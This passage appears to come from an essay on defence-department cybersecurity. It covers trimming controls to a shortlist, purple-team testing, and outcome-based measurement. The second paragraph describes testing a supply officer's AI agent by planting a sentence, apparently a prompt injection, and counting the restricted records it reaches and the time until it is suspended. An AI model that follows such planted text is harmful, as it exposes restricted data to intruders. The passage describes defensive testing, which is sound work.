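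Hornberger called for narrowing the activities that programme offices must prioritise to eight to ten, because "we can't live in a world where we're applying 10,000 controls anymore". An office with a few urgent tasks may finish them properly, while one with 91 may settle for filling in forms. However, an attacker needs only one neglected weakness, and all 91 activities remain the department's target. His proposal makes the most sense as a way to decide which activities to do first. Purple teams could help to choose the shortlist by switching off one control at a time in a test environment and seeing how far an attack gets without it.

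Bird wants agencies to "stop proving that controls exist and start proving that they actually work". He would judge agencies by how little an intruder can accomplish, how quickly they contain the intrusion, and how well their work continues. A team could measure all three for the supply officer's agent by planting the same sentence before and after a change to the gateway. The team would compare the number of restricted records the agent reached, the minutes until someone suspended it, and whether the commander still had an accurate summary when he needed it.

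Such results would be far more useful if other units could rely on them, but that requires similar systems. If every base configures its gateway differently, a clean test at one is no evidence about the next, and each has to run its own. Harper reports that Stanton wants a standard architecture for a related reason. He argues that the department could not adapt quickly enough to changing conditions without one.
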